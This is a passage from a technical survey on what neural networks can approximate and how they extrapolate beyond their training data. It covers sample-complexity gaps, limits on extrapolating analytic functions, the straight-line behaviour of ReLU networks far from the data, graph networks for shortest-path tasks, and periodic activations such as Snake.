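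The number of inputs, d, still affects the constant C_f. In d dimensions there are far more high frequencies than low ones, so C_f is finite only if f̂ falls off faster than about 1/|ω|^(d+1), which requires functions of many inputs to be very smooth.

A wave of frequency k and height 1 has C_f = k. The sum sin 4θ + sin 14θ has C_f = 18, while sin 4θ alone has 4, so Barron's bound requires about 20 times as many units for the sum. High frequencies therefore increase the number of units needed to represent a function as well as the time needed to learn it. Barron's constant is also related to the quantity that determines which function training selects. If a fixed kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/k², training from a zero output selects the fit with the smallest sum of k²c_k², where c_k is the amplitude of wave k. Barron's constant is the corresponding sum of k|c_k|. Both sums are small for a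 function made mostly of low-frequency waves, so such a function needs few units and is close to what training favors.

Whether a network can represent a high frequency is a separate question from whether gradient descent will learn it. The network in the ten-wave experiment by Rahaman and colleagues was far larger than it needed to be to represent the waves, and it still learned the slow ones first, so lack of capacity can't explain that order. Yarotsky's sawtooth is a more extreme example in deep networks. Applying the tooth function ten times gives 512 teeth with only about 30 units. However, the sawtooth requires precise settings in every layer, because each later layer doubles the effect of an error in an earlier one, so gradient descent from a random start has little chance of finding it. Rahaman and colleagues also found that small random changes to the parameters destroy high frequencies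 first, which is consistent with this sensitivity.

### The theory-to-practice gap

Knowing that small networks can approximate a function very well does not guarantee that a learner can recover the function from a small number of samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved this in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*.

They considered all functions on the unit cube that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights can match to within n^(−α), for every n. A large α means that the error falls quickly as the network grows. They then asked how fast the worst-case error can fall with the number of samples m, for any algorithm that sees the function only through its values at m points. This includes gradient descent in all its variants. If the networks have at most ℓ layers, where ℓ is at least 3, and the size of their weights has a fixed limit, the best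 possible error is of order m^(−β), with

β = (1/d) · α / (⌊ℓ/2⌋ + α),

where ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is half of ℓ, rounded down. With five inputs, four layers and α = 2, β is 0.1. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about three times as many weights but ten billion times as many samples. However large α is, β never exceeds 1/d, and if the number of layers has no limit, β is zero.

The difficulty comes from narrow spikes. In d dimensions, m samples leave gaps about m^(−1/d) wide. A ReLU network can put a spike inside such a gap and output zero everywhere else, and making the spike narrower takes larger weights or more layers but few extra units. An algorithm whose samples are all zero can't distinguish the spike from the zero function, so its answer is off by at least half the spike's height for one of the two. Polynomials don't have this problem because they need a high degree, and therefore many coefficients,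 to form a narrow spike. Grohs and Voigtlaender note that the classical approximation rates for polynomials can be achieved from samples.

The gap is smaller for mean-square error because a narrow spike adds little to an average. In the same example, the best exponent lies between 1/3 and 1, whatever the number of input variables. But a small mean-square error is of little use if a shift concentrates the new inputs around the spike.

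Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) sharpen the result in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*. For mean-square error with d inputs, the exponent on the number of samples is at most ½ + 1/d, whatever the approximation rate. With 100 inputs, cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes at least about 90 times as many samples. The paper also extends the gap to neural operators, which map one function to another. For these, the exponent is at most ½ for mean-square error. For the largest error over a compact set of input functions, no convergence rate that is a power of the number of samples can be guaranteed.

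All of these results describe the worst case over a class of functions, and assume only that networks can approximate the target well. Assuming that the target is also smooth rules out the spikes. The theorems therefore show that a good approximation rate alone is not a reason to expect training to succeed, but they don't show that it will fail on a particular problem.

Experiments had already suggested such a gap. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained ReLU networks on functions with up to eight inputs, mostly using about 1,000 samples or fewer. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, which looks for a polynomial with few significant coefficients. On very smooth functions, for which approximation theory guarantees that highly accurate networks exist, the trained networks rarely got beyond four digits of accuracy,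 while compressed sensing reliably reached six or seven. Some very large networks fitted the training points almost to the limit of the computer's precision but still had large errors between those points.

The training method also mattered. In one test, Adcock and Dexter trained the same ten-layer network on the same kind of data with plain stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, a widely used variant that adapts its step sizes. None of the 20 runs with plain gradient descent reached the target loss within 50,000 epochs, although suitable weights existed. With Adam and a shrinking learning rate, all 20 runs reached it in fewer than 14,000.

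Networks did better than the polynomial method on functions with jumps. Their accuracy was modest, but the polynomial method could not handle such functions at all. Adcock and Dexter also proved that a specially designed network and training procedure can match compressed sensing on very smooth functions. The procedure imitates polynomials, so it shares their weakness on functions with jumps. The experiments covered only fully connected ReLU networks with a standard loss, and Adcock and Dexter expected some other designs to do better.

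### Approximation without a bounded region

The results so far do not constrain the network outside K. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023) shows that one hidden layer is enough to approximate some functions to within ε at every input, however large. With ReLU, sigmoid and most other common activations, these include every continuous function that tends to zero as the distance from the origin grows.

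This is surprising for functions of two or more inputs. Each hidden unit's output varies along only one direction, so it forms an endless ridge. But if we lay many low ridges across the plane at different angles, they overlap near the origin and add up to a peak. A point far away lies on only a small share of them, so the total there is close to zero.

ReLU and sigmoid networks cannot closely approximate many ordinary functions over the whole real line, including the sine. A ReLU network with one input has finitely many creases, so its output is a straight line far enough from zero. If that line slopes, its distance from the sine grows without limit, and if it is horizontal, it misses the sine by at least 1 somewhere. The worst-case error of a ReLU network of any size is therefore no better than that of a constant output of zero. The same is true of sigmoid networks, because their outputs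 level off. Networks also cannot approximate the exponential function over the whole line unless their activation is designed specially for it.

Approximating a function on an unbounded region can require more depth than on a bounded one. An example is a smoothed "and" function of two inputs, which is 1 when both are large and 0 when either is negative. On a bounded region, a sigmoid network with one hidden layer can approximate this function to any accuracy. Two hidden layers are enough to do so everywhere, but van Nuland proved that every sigmoid network with one hidden layer has an error of at least ¼ somewhere.

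Another approach is to allow larger errors farther from the origin. Neufeld and Schmocker (2024), in *Universal Approximation Results for Neural Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Function*, divide the error at input x by (1 + |x|)^γ and prove that a network can keep the result below any chosen ε > 0 at every input. The target and the activation must both grow more slowly than |x|^γ. This guarantee covers all inputs, but it is weak at distant ones. For x², with γ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the permitted error is 0.08 at x = 1 and about 13 at x = 10. At x = 100 it is about 10,300, which is more than x², so an output of zero would satisfy the bound. The sine also qualifies, for example with γ = 2, but with the same ε the permitted error is at least 1 from x = 9 onward, so an output of zero again satisfies the bound.

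A bound on the target's slope gives a more informative guarantee. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance, which here means the sum of the changes in all coordinates. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation*, show that for every L-Lipschitz function f there is a ReLU network Φ, also L-Lipschitz, with

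|f(x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Ld/(2n) + L · (distance from x to the unit cube).

The network has at most 18d(n + 1)^d nonzero parameters, where the whole number n sets its size. Earlier constructions achieved good rates by joining nearly flat pieces with very steep ones, so their slopes had no useful upper bound.

To see why such a network exists, start with one that is accurate on the cube and add a layer that replaces every coordinate below 0 with 0 and every coordinate above 1 with 1. ReLU units can do this exactly. At a point outside the cube, the network then gives the same output as at the nearest point inside, while f can have changed by at most L times the distance. This argument needs f to be L-Lipschitz everywhere. (Hong and Kratsios also state a more general corollary that limits the change in f only within the cube. That can't be enough, since f could then take any value outside.)

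The guarantee can be very loose. The sine function has L = 1, so at a distance of 2π the error bound exceeds 6, even though the sine stays between −1 and 1. If f is a straight line of slope L, the flattened network's error grows at the full rate L, whereas continuing the line would give no error.

None of these three results describes the network that training returns. Van Nuland argues by contradiction that if networks could not approximate some function in the class, an impossible mathematical object would have to exist. Neufeld and Schmocker argue similarly. Such a proof doesn't produce the weights. Hong and Kratsios construct their network, but they read its output weights from the target's values on a grid of (n + 1)^d points. Its hidden layers are the same for every target. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1L on the cube, the construction allows for about 2 × 10¹⁹ parameters.

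Their Lipschitz argument carries over to a trained network if we know three bounds. If the network's error is at most ε everywhere on the cube, its slope is at most M, and the target's slope is at most L, then its error outside the cube is at most ε + (L + M) times the distance from the cube. Some training methods and architectures enforce a limit on the network's slope. Test data can be used to estimate the average error on the cube, but they can't by themselves guarantee a bound at every point. L has to come from knowledge of the problem.

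## How far beyond the data any method can predict

A limit on the target's slope restricts its values outside the training range, but this guarantee weakens quickly with distance. Stronger assumptions about the target give better guarantees. For several such assumptions, mathematicians have worked out the best accuracy that any method, including a neural network, could achieve.

### The best possible error for an analytic function

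In *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) considered a function f known at equally spaced points between −1 and 1, with an error of at most ε at each point. They assumed f is analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series (a polynomial with infinitely many terms).

How far past 1 anyone can predict such a function depends on its behavior at complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane with the real numbers along the horizontal axis. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth at every real number but becomes infinite at i and −i, one unit above and below zero, because i² = −1. The parameter ρ comes from the largest ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 that has no point inside it where the function breaks down. It is the sum of the ellipse's half-width and half-height. For 1/(1 + x²), the ellipse passes through i and −i, so its half-height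 is 1, its half-width is √2, and ρ = 1 + √2. The ellipse crosses the real axis at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, which here is √2, or about 1.41.

Between 1 and this crossing point, the best achievable error scales as ε^α(x), where

α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ.

The full bound also includes a constant, the size of f within the ellipse, and a factor that grows near the crossing point. At x = 1, α is 1, so the error is comparable to the measurement error. At the crossing point α is 0, and better measurements no longer help. For 1/(1 + x²), the formula gives these values:

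| x | α(x) | Error scale, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Error scale, ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.00014 | 0.00000002 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

At x = 1.2, where the function's value is 0.41, measurements accurate to a millionth give an error of about 0.017, ignoring constant factors. One more correct digit there would take measurements about 2,500 times as accurate. The error can be bounded only up to x = 1.41, which is past the edge of the data by a fifth of the interval's width. This is because the assumption also allows functions that are analytic in the same ellipse but can become infinite just beyond it, even though 1/(1 + x²) itself is smooth at that point.

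A single polynomial shows why no other method can do much better. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 16 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval but reaches about 10,600 at x = 1.2. Multiplied by 10⁻⁶, it is too small to detect on the interval, yet it equals 0.0106 at x = 1.2. The scaled polynomial also stays below 1 throughout the ellipse, so it satisfies the assumptions. If every measurement is zero, the true function could be this polynomial or its negative, and any prediction at x = 1.2 is off by at least 0.0106 for one of the two. Demanet and Townsend use a sum of such polynomials to prove that the scaling in the formula is the best possible for any linear or nonlinear procedure.

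An ordinary least-squares polynomial fit with a well-chosen degree reaches this limit. A higher degree captures more of the function but also amplifies the measurement errors outside the interval. In the example, these effects balance at a degree of about 15 if the function's size in the ellipse is about 1. A stable fit of that degree takes roughly 1,000 equally spaced samples. More samples reduce the error up to that number, but beyond it they help only if the measurement errors are independent random noise, which averages out. Even then, the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so the extra digit at 1.2 would take about six million times as many. More samples from the same instrument can't remove a systematic error, such as one caused by miscalibration.

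### Stronger assumptions and longer reach

Trefethen (2019) proves in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* that approximate values of an analytic function on an interval, however accurate, put no bound on the function outside the interval unless we also know a limit on its size. Exact values would determine the function everywhere it extends.

With such a limit, predictions keep some accuracy, though often very little. Trefethen considers a function that is analytic and bounded in a strip that reaches one unit to either side of the real axis and extends infinitely in one direction. The function's values are known approximately along the strip's end. The number of correct digits falls tenfold for every 1.47 units of distance from that end, so three correct digits at a distance of 2π require about 45,000 at the start. A suitably scaled sine function satisfies these assumptions,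 so someone who knew nothing else about it would need about 45,000 correct digits to predict it to three digits one period ahead.

Entire functions, which are analytic on the whole complex plane, allow a longer reach if they don't grow too fast. Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018), in *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, studied those whose size at a complex number z is at most e^(τ|z|). The wave sin kx satisfies this with τ = k, so τ acts like a highest frequency. In their setup the signal fades away from the center, as if seen through a bell-shaped window, until noise of size ε drowns it. Leaving out a factor that varies very slowly with ε, the farthest point at which any method can recover the function is proportional to

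(1/τ) · log(1/ε).

Halving the highest frequency doubles this distance. Doubling it through better measurements requires squaring ε, for example from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². Low-frequency functions are therefore predictable farther from the data, but the distance in wavelengths grows only in proportion to the number of accurate digits. Batenkov and colleagues prove that no method can do meaningfully better. Their proof constructs a "dark object", a function that is no larger than the noise where the measurements are informative and as large as the error bound outside that region.

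### Telling two candidates apart

These limits all rest on functions that nearly agree on the data and separate beyond them. Aguilar and colleagues use the same idea to bound the probability of choosing the right function. Suppose that one of two known candidates generated n training examples, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let ε_W be a bound on the root-mean-square difference between the candidates under the training distribution, which covers only a window W. A test examines the data and names one candidate. For at least one of the two, the test is right with a probability of at most

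Φ(√n · ε_W / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The n outputs that each candidate predicts form a point in n-dimensional space, and the two candidates' points are typically about √n · ε_W apart. Noise shifts the observed data away from the true point, but only the shift along the line between the points matters, and its standard deviation is σ. The best test picks the point nearer to the data. It fails when the noise moves the data more than halfway along that line toward the wrong point, and Φ gives the probability that the test succeeds.

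For the sine and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial between −π and π, ε_W is about 0.0016. With 128 examples and noise of 0.1, the bound is 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. Raising the bound to 95% takes about 42,000 examples. If two candidates agree exactly on the window, the bound stays at 50% for any number of examples. The bound applies to every procedure that uses only data from the window, including cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and scores the candidates on it.

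When the noise is small or there are many examples, the bound approaches 100% and rules nothing out. The data in the sine experiment had no noise, so the two candidates were distinguishable in principle, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore does not explain why the network failed beyond the window with x as input, although it succeeded with sin x and cos x. With x as input, the network learned a continuation that fitted neither candidate.

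### Supplying the missing assumption

SINDy, a method that looks for formulas with few terms, continued the same data very differently. When Aguilar and colleagues let it use powers of x up to the ninth, it continued the polynomial with an error of 0.0%. It also fitted a polynomial to the sine's values, and its error against the sine exceeded 9,999%. When they gave it sin x and cos x as inputs, it continued the sine perfectly.

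They also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights. TabPFN predicts missing entries in a table from the other rows. Its error on the sine beyond the window was 226.2% with x as input and 0.1% with sin x and cos x. These two waves repeat, so an input beyond π produces values that the examples already cover, and the model only has to interpolate. TimesFM, a forecasting model for time series, had an error of 8.9% without the waves and 1.0% with them. Pretraining seems to have biased it toward periodic continuations. When the context came from the polynomial, TimesFM still continued it much like a sine, and its error was 99.8%.

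A suitable representation doesn't always turn extrapolation into interpolation. In another test, the target was x², with training inputs from 1 to 2 and test inputs from 2 to 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into a straight line, and linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. TabPFN had an error of 85.4% on the same logarithms, because the larger inputs were still outside the training range. A method benefits from this representation only if it can continue a straight line beyond the range of its examples.

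Real data gave a similar result. Linear regression and a neural network were trained on 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then used to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets farther out. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the distance and the star's mass. Linear regression on these logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the outer planets. The neural network had an error of 60.9% with the same logarithms and 79.0% with the untransformed values, although it fitted the inner planets to within 7% in both cases.

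A slightly wrong assumption can also go unnoticed when a network is tested only inside the training window. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on a periodic target with two inputs and supplied waves whose frequency was 10% too low. Inside the window, the average error was 0.004, no worse than the 0.008 with the correct frequency. Outside, it was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency. With raw inputs, the error outside was 0.554, so the slightly wrong assumption was still better than none. In a related test with four interacting inputs, however, supplying the correct waves for only some of the inputs gave larger errors outside the window than supplying none.

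### Measurements just past the boundary

Examples from outside the training window can help to choose between assumptions. Aguilar and colleagues fitted four models to noisy values of sin x between −π and 0: a combination of sin x and cos x, polynomials of degree seven and nine, and a straight line. They then tried to select the model that would predict best between π and 3π. Cross-validation on the training window selected the sine-and-cosine model in 81.3% of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the rest. Scoring the models on 100 additional examples between 0 and π selected the sine-and-cosine model in every trial.

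That comparison favors the second method, because the additional region is as wide as the training window. With 100 examples and a narrower strip of width 0.02, the method chose correctly in 66% of trials, which is worse than cross-validation. It chose correctly in 90% of trials with a width of 0.16, about 5% of the training window, and in 99% with a width of 0.64.

A wider strip makes the candidates easier to tell apart because their difference grows with distance beyond the boundary. If the difference grows by at least r per unit of distance, its root-mean-square value over a strip of width δ is at least rδ/√3. If it grows at exactly that rate, doubling the width doubles this value, which helps distinguish the candidates as much as taking four times as many measurements.

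This approach requires measurements from outside the original window, which may be expensive or impossible to obtain. Even with them, two functions that agree up to the end of the strip and separate later remain just as hard to tell apart. The 100% success rate also depended on a list of four candidates that included the right one.

### What a restricted class of functions makes possible

The indistinguishability argument shows that extrapolation needs an assumption from outside the data, but it doesn't rule out good assumptions. How much uncertainty remains depends on which functions we allow. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines "extrapolation uncertainty" as the most that two models in a chosen class can disagree within a given distance of the training support if they agree everywhere on it. Restricting the class can reduce this uncertainty.

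For some classes, we can calculate how much an error can grow before collecting any data from the new region. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, define the worst-case transfer coefficient Γ as the largest possible ratio

(average of g² over the new region) / (average of g² over the training region)

for any nonzero function g in the class. If the difference between the true function and the fitted one belongs to the class, its mean squared error in the new region is at most Γ times the error in the training region. When the class consists of weighted sums of fixed features, such as 1, x and x², Γ is the largest number λ that solves Aw = λBw for some nonzero list of weights w. The matrices A and B contain the average products of pairs of features over the new region and the training region.

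Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the new inputs between 1 and 3. For straight lines, Γ is about 14, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in the training region can grow to at most 0.037. For quadratics, Γ is about 254, and the same error can grow to 0.16. If the class contains every function, Γ is infinite.

Wei and colleagues tested this approach on phase transitions, where a material or fluid changes its behavior at a critical point. In a magnet, for example, the free energy is lowest at zero magnetization above the critical temperature but has two separate low points below it. The methods had to predict the free energy below the critical temperature from data above it. The other cases were a liquid mixture that separates, a fluid heated from below, an electron interacting with a vibrating crystal, and laboratory measurements of a superconductor.

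Polynomial regression and two kernel methods recovered the main features of the unseen phase in all five cases. In the four cases with a known critical point to recover, they located it to within 5%, while a standard neural network was off by 11% to 34%. But the network had the smallest error on the fluid's temperature profile, 9.8% against 11% to 16% for the others. That profile doesn't change with the strength of the heating in the region to be predicted, and the network's output happened to level off there.

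These successes depended on choosing a suitable class. Physical theory gave a reason to expect a low-degree polynomial near the critical point, and for the magnet the polynomial class contained the true function exactly. In the other four cases the class only approximated the true function, so the theorem didn't strictly apply, although the observed errors stayed within the calculated bound. The bound measures only how far an error within the class can grow, so it can't be used to detect a wrong class.

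### Is smoothness enough?

Spectral bias favors smooth functions, so smoothness is a natural choice for the missing assumption. It can be enough for predicting a short distance beyond the data. Suppose we know that the target's second derivative never exceeds 1 in absolute value, as is true of the sine, and we know the target's value and slope exactly at the edge of the data. Continuing in a straight line then gives an error of at most d²/2 at a distance d from the edge. This bound is 0.005 at a distance of 0.1, 0.5 at a distance of 1, and 50 at a distance of 10.

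Farther away, assuming more smoothness doesn't distinguish the sine from its Taylor polynomial, as Aguilar and colleagues point out, because both have derivatives of every order. Yet between π and 3π, the typical difference between them is about 100,000 times as large as it is inside the window. The growth condition of Batenkov and colleagues doesn't distinguish them either, since both satisfy it with τ = 1. The polynomial satisfies it because its size at z is at most |z| + |z|³/3! + … + |z|⁹/9!, which is part of the series for e^|z|.

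To exclude the polynomial, we need to know something about the target far from the data, for example that it always stays between −1 and 1 or that it repeats every 2π. We can't even tell from the examples whether the target stays smooth outside the region they cover, because a target that is smooth throughout that region may still bend sharply just past its edge.

Spectral bias also favors smoothness only in the network's output, but these guarantees require the target to be smooth. If both are smooth and they match in value and slope at the edge of the data, they stay close just beyond it. For example, if neither second derivative ever exceeds 1 in size, the output and the target differ by at most d² at a distance d from the edge.

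## How networks extend a function beyond its training range

Farther from the edge of the data, the error depends on how the network extrapolates, which the activation function largely determines. Researchers understand this best for ReLU networks.

### The last piece of a ReLU network

With one input and one hidden layer, a ReLU network computes

f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ max(wᵢx + bᵢ, 0).

Each unit is zero on one side of the point −bᵢ/wᵢ and a sloping line on the other, so it adds one kink to the graph. To the right of the last kink, every unit with a positive weight wᵢ is active and every unit with a negative weight outputs zero. The slope there is constant and equals the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units with positive weights. To the left of the first kink, the slope is the same sum over the units with negative weights.

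With several inputs, the creases divide the input space into finitely many regions, and the output is linear within each. A straight path away from the origin crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that this holds for networks of any depth. Far out in any direction, the output approaches a straight line whose slope and offset depend only on the direction.

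For a network fitted to x² between −3 and 3, the line 6x − 9 approximates the continuation beyond 3. The network's slope there is usually a little below 6, because its last linear segment cuts across the curve instead of being tangent to it at 3. For example, a segment that meets the curve at x = 2.5 and x = 3 has a slope of 5.5. Extended to x = 10, it gives 47.5, while 6x − 9 gives 51.

Counting regions doesn't reveal where the last crease lies. A network could have creases far outside the training range and bend many times before it straightens out. Xu and colleagues addressed this with a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks (those with one hidden layer) in what they call the NTK regime: infinite width, random starting parameters with a certain scaling, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is the squared error. Let v be any direction from the origin and t the distance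 along it. As t grows, the slope of the output along v approaches a constant β_v, and for every h > 0,

|(f((t + h)v) − f(tv)) / h − β_v| < ε

once t is of order 1/ε. The bound on the slope's deviation therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

This rate may come from the positions of the creases. An infinitely wide network has infinitely many creases, so its output need not become exactly straight. Its parameters barely move during training, so the creases stay close to their random starting positions. If w and b follow the same bell curve centered at zero, the share of creases more than t units out on one side is about 1/(πt), or 3% at a distance of 10 and 0.3% at 100.

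The constants in the theorem depend on the training data and the direction, so it doesn't give the distance at which a particular network becomes nearly straight. Xu and colleagues tested this with their straight-line fits, which covered networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They report in the main text that R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they report that this was true of more than 96% of results. An R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence of straightness than it may seem, since a line fitted to x² between 3 and 6 has an R² of 0.993. The experiments show that the outputs bend little just outside the data, but the theorem and the structure of the network are stronger evidence for straight lines.

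A network that continues in straight lines beyond its training range can match only targets that are nearly straight along each direction from the origin. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, but did well on linear functions. With suitable training settings, they also learned the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has creases but is straight along each direction from the origin.

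### Linear targets and missing directions

Even when the target is linear, a ReLU network can extrapolate with the wrong slope in directions that the training data do not cover. Suppose the target is 2x, all the training inputs are positive, and the units have no constant term. A unit with a negative weight outputs zero at every training input, so its gradient is zero and training never changes it. If the network initially outputs zero everywhere, it learns 2x for positive inputs but still outputs zero for negative ones. Linear regression without a constant term would learn the correct slope from a single example.

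Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime converges to a linear target at every input, however distant, as the number of training examples grows, if the training support covers every direction. This means that the support contains a connected set that includes, for every nonzero vector w, some positive multiple of w. A cube with the origin inside it meets this condition. For d-dimensional inputs, as few as 2d examples can suffice if they are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives.

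They tested the condition by leaving some directions out of the training data. When the data covered all directions, the networks extrapolated linear targets with small errors. The errors were much larger when one input was constant, or when 1, 16 or 32 of the inputs took only negative values. No method could learn the effect of an input that never varies. But linear regression can handle inputs of only one sign, so the failures on one-sided data come from the network's greater flexibility.

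Whether data cover all directions depends partly on how they are encoded. Pixel brightness is usually a number from 0 to 255, so no image lies in a direction with a negative component. Subtracting the average image moves the origin into the middle of the data, but the data still don't cover every direction if some pixels are black in every training image. Xu and colleagues suggest that misleading correlations, such as camels that appear only in deserts, do harm partly because the missing combinations of features also violate the theorem's condition.

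### Building the nonlinearity into the network

Few useful tasks are linear, but many consist of linear steps joined by a few simple nonlinear ones. Xu and colleagues hypothesized that a network can extrapolate on such a task if its architecture or input format already performs the nonlinear steps, so that the trained parts only have to learn linear functions.

They tested this on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds. In each round, a small trained network processes each neighbor's numbers, and a fixed operation, usually a sum, combines the results. Every node uses the same small network, so a graph neural network can handle graphs of any size.

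One of the tasks was to find the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating the update

d_new(u) = minimum over neighbors v of [d(v) + w(v, u)],

where d(v) is the best distance found so far for node v and w(v, u) is the length of the edge. If the graph network combines results by taking their minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition. If it combines them by summing, the trained part has to imitate the minimum, which is nonlinear.

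The networks that used sums had an average error of 6.1% on graphs similar to the training graphs and 43.8% on unfamiliar graphs, which included new sizes, structures, edge lengths and node features. For a second task, finding the largest number of edges at any node (the maximum degree), the errors were 6.5% and 70.6%. Networks that used a minimum for the first task and a maximum for the second had errors of 0.0% on both kinds of graph.

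A suitable architecture still needs varied training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a one-layer graph network in the NTK regime learns to compute a graph's maximum degree if the training graphs differ enough in their largest and smallest degrees. Every node in a cycle has two neighbors, so training only on cycles violates this condition. The table gives the average extrapolation errors of networks that had the right operation built in but were trained on only one type of graph.

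| Training graphs | Maximum degree | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths (nodes in a single line) | 94.5% | 33.6% |
| Trees (no loops) | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Cycles | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Ladders | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| Four neighbors per node | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| General graphs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Expanders (few edges, well connected) | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Complete graphs (all pairs joined) | 0.1% | 8.9% |

Trees were ideal for one task and poor for the other. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so the training data never require choosing between routes.

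The nonlinearity can also go into the inputs. In a third task, the network had to predict the velocities of objects that attract one another by gravity. When it received each object's mass, position and velocity, the average error was 1.2% on familiar cases, 6.3% with new masses and 11.0% with new distances. Xu and colleagues then added to each pair of objects u and v the quantity

m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³,

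where m is mass and x is position. The errors fell to 0.7%, 1.1% and 1.5%. The new input contains no information that was missing before, since anyone could calculate it from the masses and positions. But apart from a constant, it is Newton's formula for the pull of one object on another, so the network only had to add up the pulls and update the velocity.

### Activations other than ReLU

A network with tanh units levels off far from the data, because each unit does. Ziyin and colleagues proved this for any depth, with a final value that depends on the direction away from the data. The output can keep changing for some distance before it levels off. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with sigmoid units, which also flatten out, on x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its output rose past the boundary value of 9 and leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

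GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A single GELU unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that a network of these units usually doesn't level off on either side. Their 64-unit network for x² had 34 units with positive input weights, which gave it a slope of 5.50 on the far right, and 30 with negative input weights, which gave it a slope of −5.93 on the far left. At x = 200, the network's output was about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000. In a larger test, 14 of 15 networks grew without limit on both sides.

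Networks extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but failed on the other targets tested. Units that square their input worked for quadratic targets in two-layer networks but not in four-layer ones. Each squaring layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, as *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes for networks built from multiplications. A four-layer network with three such layers therefore produces polynomials of degree 8. If training leaves an unwanted term of 0.000001x⁸, the error is less than 0.01 at x = 3 but 100 at x = 10, where the output is twice the correct value of x².

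Other parts of a network can override the activation's behavior. Layer normalization, a standard component of language models, rescales the values within a layer to a fixed average and spread. If an input becomes ten times as large, the values in the layer grow roughly tenfold, and the normalization cancels this growth. Ziomek and Whittle (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded at all inputs. They also showed that many kinds of networks without it can produce extremely large outputs, and they found the same pattern in experiments with finite-width networks. The straight-line forecast therefore doesn't apply to every network with ReLU or GELU units. The bound prevents errors caused by extremely large outputs, but it also means the network can't follow a target as simple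 as 2x indefinitely.

### Periodic targets

Since neither a straight line nor a constant can follow a wave, Ziyin and colleagues proposed a different activation for periodic targets, called Snake:

x + sin²(ax)/a.

It rises overall but has a ripple whose frequency depends on a. If one Snake unit receives x and another receives −x, their sum is

2 sin²(ax)/a = (1 − cos 2ax)/a.

Snake units can be combined so that their rising parts cancel, leaving a pure wave. With more units, a network can add such waves to build a Fourier series. Ziyin and colleagues proved that a wide enough Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous periodic function with a piecewise continuous slope, to any accuracy and at every real input.

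"Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It" proves a "universal extrapolation theorem" for networks with the activation x + sin²(ax)/a, but the theorem guarantees only that parameters exist for extending a periodic function beyond the training range. Training has to find the right frequency and make the linear terms cancel. A leftover slope of 0.001 causes an error of 10 at x = 10,000. In the paper's test on a sine wave, with a = 10, the network continued the wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. The paper recommends a between 5 and 50 for data likely to be periodic, and about 0.5 for ordinary tasks such as image classification.

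Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*. In their tests, Snake networks consistently failed to extrapolate periodic signals, whether *a* was fixed or learned. The networks often settled on high frequencies. When *a* is large, a Snake unit has only a tiny ripple, so the network could use it as a nearly straight line and fit the data piece by piece.

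Training usually failed to find the right frequency even with a single unit. Belcak and Wattenhofer generated data from one Snake function with frequency parameter a = 1 and trained one Snake unit on them, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of runs ended at a = 1. Two waves with slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step across a long training window, so the loss has many local minima as a changes, and gradient descent usually stops in the nearest one.

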